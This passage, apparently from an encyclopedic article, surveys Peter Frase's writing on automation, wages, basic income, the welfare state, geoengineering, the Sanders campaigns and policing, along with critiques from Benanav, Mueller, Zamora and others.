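Frase accepted the figures and said that cheap labour helped explain them. He had first made this argument in 2011 against the economist Tyler Cowen, who blamed stagnant American incomes on a shortage of easy new inventions. Frase proposed that low pay also holds back innovation, because it removes the incentive to invent and install machines. He cited a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scarce labour speeds the development of labour-saving technology. He also pointed to historians who think labour shortages helped the United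 States advance faster than Britain in the nineteenth century.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test. He could read fast productivity growth as evidence that machines are replacing workers, and slow growth as evidence that workers are too cheap to replace. The minimum wage offers a better test. To answer the fear that a higher minimum would drive firms out of business, Frase cited research going back to David Card and Alan Krueger that found little loss of employment. But if employment barely falls, employers cannot be replacing many people with machines, at least in the short run. Frase had noticed this problem in 2015 in an argument by the economist Jared Bernstein, who said that low wages discourage automation but added that higher wages would not reduce employment much. Frase said this "sort of undercuts the point".

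The decision to automate depends as much on the price of the machine as on the wage. If the price of the checkout machine falls from $12 to $9 an hour, it replaces a cashier who earns $10 and has never had a raise. Job losses in an occupation are therefore weak evidence for Frase's account unless similar employers who pay different wages also automate at different rates. The same caution applies to office work. *Ours to Master* noted in 2015 that automation was already reaching "intellectuals and writers", but cheaper software could displace them even if their pay didn't rise.

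### Benanav: too little growth

In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Aaron Benanav grouped *Four Futures* with books that expect machines to transform the labour market, which he called the automation discourse. He called Frase's exploration of the outcomes thoughtful but rejected the diagnosis behind this literature. According to Science for the People's *Rage Against the Machines*, Benanav argues that workers are left to compete for whatever jobs there are because of economic stagnation, caused by deindustrialisation, low investment and too much manufacturing capacity.

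Jobs can become scarce even without rapid automation. If output grows by 5 percent a year and productivity by 4, employers need about 1 percent more hours of work. If output grows by 1 percent and productivity by 2, they need about 1 percent fewer, even though machines are spreading more slowly.

This is compatible with Frase's account of slow productivity growth, because workers who compete for scarce jobs are cheap to hire, but it conflicts with his account of manufacturing. In *Stop Digging* he attributed the loss of American factory jobs more to technology than to offshoring, and noted that output was at a record high. The two explanations also imply different effects of higher wages. Frase expects higher wages to make firms invest in machines, but a firm that already has more capacity than it can sell may close a plant instead, which eliminates jobs without making anyone more productive.

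### Mueller: slow the machines down

The media scholar Gavin Mueller objected to Frase's optimism about technology. In *The Rise of the Machines* (Jacobin, 2013), he described a summer job at McDonald's, where the till calculated the change, the drinks machine filled the cup and timers ran most of the kitchen, so employees needed to know almost nothing. Such machines complicate Frase's choice between replacing workers and treating them as machines, because they keep a person at the counter but make that person easier to control and replace.

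Mueller suggested putting new technology on hold until "after the revolution". In *Class, Technology, and Transit Strikes* (2013), Frase replied that this position helped Silicon Valley's executives, who would rather debate innovation than class. His example was that year's strike on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. Managers said a rule requiring union agreement to changes in working practices kept them from replacing fax machines with email. The union said the rule stopped managers from punishing people who complained, and it accepted new technology in its own offer. Frase favoured giving workers what they wanted and then automating, with generous benefits and retraining for those who lost their jobs. Yet unions can also use such a rule to delay new machines, so giving workers more power does not always speed up automation.

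The two agreed more than the exchange suggests. In *The Dialectic of Technology* (2012), Frase had already rejected the idea that socialists could keep the economy much as it is and just change who runs it. His 2015 editorial called for an "enlightened Luddism" and cited the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who showed that English workers often broke machines to force concessions from employers, not because they hated machinery.

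Mueller developed his case in a later book, *Breaking Things at Work*. In an extract, *Decelerate Now* (2020), he argued that constant reorganisation gives workers no time to recover, let alone fight, so the left should slow technological change while it builds its strength. He cited a Pew poll in which 85 percent of Americans wanted to restrict automation to the most dangerous work. Frase would accept automation and fight over the proceeds, whereas Mueller doubts that workers will still be strong enough to win that fight. Frase's own editorial partly supports Mueller. Frase recalls that radical autoworkers in Detroit saw automation as the start of a new stage of class struggle, but that most autoworkers ended up with neither well-paid jobs nor a growing share of the wealth.

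## Beyond the welfare state: basic income, ecology and socialist strategy

Frase has also written about what happens when workers do become strong. His main example is the decades after the Second World War, when governments in rich countries kept unemployment low and expanded pensions, health care and unemployment insurance. He thinks this welfare state was worth winning but could not last.

Frase made the argument in December 2014 in "Beyond the Welfare State", a reply to an interview with the sociologist Daniel Zamora about the philosopher Michel Foucault. Zamora thought Foucault had been too friendly to neoliberalism, the free-market politics that replaced the post-war order, and had wrongly treated social insurance as an instrument of control, like the prison or the barracks. Frase answered that the post-war order had satisfied neither employers nor workers. Employers faced shrinking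 profits and workers who no longer feared unemployment. Workers had higher pay, but many also wanted free time and more control over their work. The agencies that protected people from poverty also supervised them by deciding who deserved help and on what terms. Frase concluded that a left that only opposes neoliberalism will end up trying to restore the order that broke down.

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 and earns 70, leaving the employer a profit of 30. If the wage rises by 10 percent while output and prices stay the same, the profit falls to 23, almost a quarter less. Both sides can gain as long as productivity rises with pay, as it did in the best post-war years.

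### Building the crisis

Frase thinks the conflict is ultimately over power. He explained why in *Building the Crisis* (2016), which Jacobin republished that June as *Social Democracy's Breaking Point*. Patrick Iber and Mike Konczal had used the ideas of Karl Polanyi to explain Bernie Sanders's campaign. Polanyi held that people will always resist being turned into commodities, so a democracy should keep markets within limits. Frase supported the reforms this implies and called himself "very much a 'reformist'" in his daily politics. He then applied Erik Olin Wright's three tests for any alternative society: whether people would want it, could get there, and could stay there. He thought welfare capitalism was better than the present, though he wanted to abolish wage labour and not just improve it. He also thought welfare capitalism was achievable, but he did not think it could last.

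Frase's reasoning extends Kalecki's argument about the threat of dismissal. Once that threat weakens, unions grow and strikes spread until workers begin to challenge the owners' control of property, a stage Frase called the "Kalecki point". Employers will then sacrifice profits to regain control, by refusing to invest, moving money abroad or backing government attacks on unions. Either workers take over the owners' property or the owners restore their power. Frase read the right-wing turn of the 1980s as owners restoring their power. He also cited François Mitterrand's government in France, which retreated under pressure from capital, and Sweden's failed Meidner Plan, under which large firms would have issued shares to union-run funds, gradually giving workers ownership of the firms.

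He therefore wanted socialists to win reforms while preparing for the crisis that success would bring. In *High Tide Socialism in Low Tide Times* (2018), he distinguished the "low tide" since 2008, when weak unions and low pay had provoked protest, from a "high tide" in which a strong labour movement tests what owners will accept. He worked with people pursuing low-tide reforms but thought they were wrong to put off the harder problem of preparing for that crisis. He admitted that he did not know what a Meidner Plan with enough force behind it would look like. He hoped to write a book about this soon, but does not seem to have published one.

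Frase argues convincingly that full employment makes employers uneasy, but less convincingly that only two outcomes are possible. Sweden abandoned the Meidner Plan and still kept a generous welfare state. His own figures for Germany, where taxes and benefits kept inequality flat while market incomes became more unequal, also suggest that a compromise can survive for a long time. The historian Robert Brenner explains the crisis differently, blaming the long economic downturn on worldwide overcapacity. *Let Us Be Terrible*, an attack on Jacobin published in the Brooklyn Rail in April 2016, faulted the magazine's editors for neglecting him. If Brenner is right, the post-war bargain would have come under strain even if workers had been obedient.

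Frase accepted that governments could stabilise welfare capitalism by disciplining workers through police, prisons and strict conditions on benefits instead of fear of dismissal. He drew on the historian Elizabeth Hinton, who showed that Lyndon Johnson's administration expanded income support and health care while its War on Crime increased surveillance of the poor, especially the black poor. Frase therefore saw campaigns against these forms of discipline as part of the class struggle. His argument fits the United States much better than the Nordic countries, which combine generous benefits with small prison populations.

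He returned to policing in *Police State of Exception* (2018), after a talk by Alex Vitale, who argues that police exist to manage inequality. Frase added that television dramas such as *Law & Order* protect the reputation of the police by pitting likeable detectives against a few corrupt colleagues.

### Zamora's case against a basic income

In *The Case Against a Basic Income*, Zamora (2017) defended public services and full employment against basic income, which Frase had supported since his first Jacobin essay. Zamora argued that interest in the policy grows when the left is losing and people stop expecting anything better.

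Zamora said a small payment would do little to reduce poverty, and cited simulations for Britain by the think tank Compass. Paying each adult £292 a month and abolishing means-tested benefits would raise child poverty by 10 percent. Paying working-age adults £284 and keeping most benefits would cut child poverty from 16 to 9 percent, but poverty among working-age people only from 13.9 to 12 percent. That version would require new taxes worth 6.5 percent of GDP. Zamora put the cost of eradicating poverty in a rich country at about 1 percent of GDP, and suggested paying every jobless person a benefit at the poverty line.

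A payment large enough to live on would be far more expensive. The French economist Yann Moulier-Boutang proposed €1,100 a month on top of existing benefits. For about 66 million people, that would cost €871 billion a year, or 35 percent of France's GDP. Zamora argued that a movement able to win such a payment would already have the power to leave capitalism, so the payment could hardly be the way to get there.

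However, the 35 percent is a gross cost. Comparing it with the cost of a targeted benefit exaggerates the difference, because someone who receives €13,200 a year and pays €13,200 more in tax is no worse off. Taxes would still have to rise enormously.

Zamora also feared that a small payment would push wages down, because people could afford to accept worse jobs. The economist George Stigler had recommended an income supplement as an alternative to the minimum wage in 1946, for much the same reason. Frase hopes instead that people with another income will refuse bad jobs. The effect depends largely on whether they could live on the payment alone.

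Even a generous basic income would not settle who does the hard and unpleasant work that society needs. Zamora said its supporters assume that everyone's free choices would produce a functioning economy. Like Ackerman, he thought people care about sharing both work and income fairly, so he preferred a job guarantee and shorter working hours for all.

Zamora's deepest objection to basic income is that people who receive cash still have to buy what they need on the market. He would rather spend the money on decommodification, which means making a good or service available as a right so that people don't have to buy it. He thought post-war social insurance and public services not only cushioned capitalism but also contained the beginnings of an egalitarian society.

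That claim makes Zamora more radical than the defender of humanised capitalism whom Frase had criticised in 2014. Zamora and Frase both want to shrink the market and shorten working hours. But Zamora acknowledges the welfare state's setbacks since the 1970s without explaining how a revived version would avoid them, the problem that most concerns Frase.

*A few bad arguments against basic income* (2018), from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, proposed another way to fund a basic income. The government would acquire as much capital as it could, hold it in a fund like those of Norway and Alaska, and distribute the returns equally. About 30 percent of national income goes to owners of capital, so a state that owned all capital could pay for most of Moulier-Boutang's proposal. But acquiring it would mean a transfer of ownership at least as ambitious as the Meidner Plan.

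### Four sides of the debate

In July 2018, Frase argued that the basic income debate has four sides, because the left and the right each include supporters and opponents.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | Weeks and Gorz want people to depend less on wages | Zamora wants to protect public services; many unions want better jobs |
| **Right** | Charles Murray wants to replace the welfare state | Thomas Sowell objects to separating rewards from contributions |

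Left-wing writers, whether they support or oppose a basic income, are concerned with what it would do for workers, while right-wing writers care more about preserving capitalism. Supporters on both left and right can imagine a society less centred on paid work. Even Murray, a conservative, welcomes a fall in employment because he expects people to volunteer more. Many opponents on both left and right value paid work in itself, though Frase thinks conservatives value it mainly for the lower classes.

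Frase also noticed that political opponents often predict the same effects. Weeks and traditional conservatives both expect a basic income to weaken the work ethic and women's dependence on their husbands, though only Weeks welcomes this. He cited a Canadian experiment of the 1970s in which family members could keep their payments after a marriage ended, so couples no longer had to stay together for money. The experiment supports the prediction about families but offers little evidence about whether a basic income would weaken capitalism. Murray and Zamora both expect the payment to strengthen the market.

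Frase does not simply support or oppose basic income. He adopted a distinction from The Undercommons, a Los Angeles collective, between "UBI+", a payment added to public services and other protections, and "UBI-", a payment that replaces them. Suppose two people each receive $1,000 a month, and one needs medical care costing $900. If the payment has replaced public health care, the sick person has $100 left for everything else. If public health care remains, both have $1,000. Charles Murray's plan is an example of "UBI-", since it would abolish Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security, housing subsidies and other programs.

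Frase wrote that his view of basic income's significance had "shifted considerably" over more than a decade of thinking about it. He still supported it for post-work and feminist reasons, but as employers and conservatives took up the idea, he came to insist that it accompany expanded services. This answers Zamora's fear for public services but makes his objection about cost harder to meet, since UBI+ costs more than basic income alone.

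Frase still supported cash payments. In February 2018, the Trump administration proposed replacing part of the food stamp program with boxes of food. Frase pointed out that people already couldn't use food stamps to buy hot meals, nappies or tampons, and argued for giving them money with no conditions. He thought Foucault helped explain how a state can control people through the benefits it gives them.

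The pandemic brought cash payments into mainstream politics. On 12 March 2020, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez included a basic income in a list of urgent measures, and the Republican senator Mitt Romney proposed giving adults $1,000. In *Mitt Romney's $1,000 Isn't Our Universal Basic Income* (2020), Frase welcomed the change in what politicians considered possible but objected to the label, because many of the proposals were "neither universal, basic, nor an income". A single cheque helps someone through a bad month but gives them little power to turn down a job.

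### Geoengineering and planning

Frase also wants the left to consider geoengineering, deliberate and very large-scale intervention in the climate, which is another idea with dangerous supporters. In *By Any Means Necessary*, published in Jacobin in August 2017, he began with the damage that warming seas had done to the Great Barrier Reef and argued that a socialist plan for ecological reconstruction should include geoengineering. He mentioned the essay again in *Geoengineering for the people* (2018), which welcomed the revival of the group Science for the People. Verso republished the 2017 essay in July 2019.

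In a September 2018 talk on Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *New York 2140*, Frase said that food from the countryside fed workers in nineteenth-century cities, whose waste ended up in London's gutters instead of returning nutrients to the soil. Farmers replaced the lost nutrients with bird droppings from South America and later with industrial fertiliser, so they never restored the old cycle. Frase expected the answer to climate change to involve more management of nature too. He thought the world would probably need to remove carbon from the air or block some sunlight, as well as switch to zero-carbon energy.

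The example is also a warning, because making fertiliser uses large amounts of fossil fuel, as Frase noted, so the solution to one crisis contributed to the next. The two kinds of geoengineering also carry different risks. Removing carbon reduces a cause of warming, while blocking sunlight leaves the carbon in place and must continue for as long as it stays there.

In *Against Climate Geoengineering*, a reply published by the Institute for Social Ecology, Keith Brunner agreed that the left needs a vision of ecological reconstruction. But he thought geoengineering would more likely give the ruling class control of the global temperature, open new markets and produce new weapons. He recalled that the United States had tried to use weather modification in Vietnam. MR Online took Frase's essay as a sign that Jacobin was drifting towards ecomodernism, which looks to advanced technology to solve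 environmental problems. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog contrasted Frase with Benjamin Fong, who blamed the climate crisis on capitalism. In his talk, Frase also blames capitalism and expects companies to profit from climate disasters, but he does not explain who would control geoengineering if it were needed before capitalism ended. Brunner's objection is strongest on this point.

Frase also reviewed *The People's Republic of Walmart*, a 2019 book by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, for In These Times. They argue that giant corporations, although odious, demonstrate the large-scale central planning that socialists need. Walmart's managers use sales data to decide what stock each store should receive, which shows that a large organisation can coordinate supplies without an internal market where stores bid against one another. But Walmart still pays its suppliers market prices and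 judges its plans by profit, so the example does not show how a society would decide what to produce. The socialism in *Four Futures* avoids part of this difficulty by keeping some markets within limits set politically.

### Sanders and the long game

Frase treated the Sanders campaigns as a way to build a movement. On 16 March 2016, the day after Sanders lost heavily in the primaries, he published "The Long March" in Jacobin. He called the campaign a social movement that happened to be working through an election, and a successor to Occupy and Black Lives Matter. He thought the most revealing results were the defeats of two local prosecutors, Anita Alvarez in Chicago and Tim McGinty in Cleveland, who had both faced protests over their handling of police killings.

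The Brooklyn Rail accused Frase of changing the purpose of Sanders's campaign after it failed. It added that Jacobin had criticised Occupy for avoiding political power, and now scolded Sanders's supporters for caring too much about winning it. The complaint about timing is fair, and the prosecutors' defeats are better evidence of the strength of Black Lives Matter than of anything Sanders had achieved.

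Later events further supported Frase's argument. By August 2017, the DSA had grown from 6,000–8,000 members to 25,000. Frase credited both Sanders, who had popularised the term "democratic socialism", and Donald Trump, whose victory led activists to look for an organisation to join. Frase was surprised, since about a decade earlier he had discussed with other members how to let the DSA die. The growth shows that an unsuccessful campaign can strengthen a movement, but it does not show how much Sanders contributed.

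Frase distinguished Sanders's programme from his own. In October 2018 he called Sanders "a New Deal liberal" and described his reforms as part of low-tide socialism. Frase's In These Times article on the 2020 race included the advice "Endorse, but play the long game."

### When the police resist

Winning office may not be enough if officials cannot control the police. In *Blue Order*, first published in Jacobin in 2020, Frase described how police in Portsmouth, Virginia, charged the state senator Louise Lucas with a felony over damage to a Confederate monument. They also named the city's elected prosecutor as a possible witness, apparently to force her off the case. A Minneapolis councillor who wanted to defund the police accused them of responding more slowly to calls from his ward. Conservatives could be targets too, as when a private investigator followed a Republican councillor home during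 union contract negotiations in Costa Mesa, California.

Frase called the police part of an "actually existing deep state" in local government, with ties to business and especially to property developers. He compared their possible resistance to the coup against Salvador Allende in Chile, and imagined many smaller versions bringing down mayors and councils. He still thought the left should contest elections, because a movement that relied only on protest would be outgunned. He thought it should also cut police budgets and use demonstrations to weaken public support for the police. He noted that large majorities had come to see George Floyd's killing as part of a wider problem, while only a minority had seen similar deaths in 2014 that way.

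The cases show that police sometimes intimidate politicians, but not how often, and some rely on the politicians' own accusations. Frase recognised that motives are hard to separate. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, protected the police from budget cuts even after they attacked him publicly. He may have feared them, or he may have been serving real estate donors who wanted a strong police force.

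"Blue Order" is also the newest essay on Jacobin's list of Frase's articles. Judging by its contents, he wrote it between August 2020, when the police charged Lucas, and that November's presidential election. The latest dated post on his blog, from 15 June 2025, is a version of the essay that still describes the 2020 vote as upcoming. His most recent essay with a known date is therefore from 2020, and no dated record shows him doing editorial work since then.
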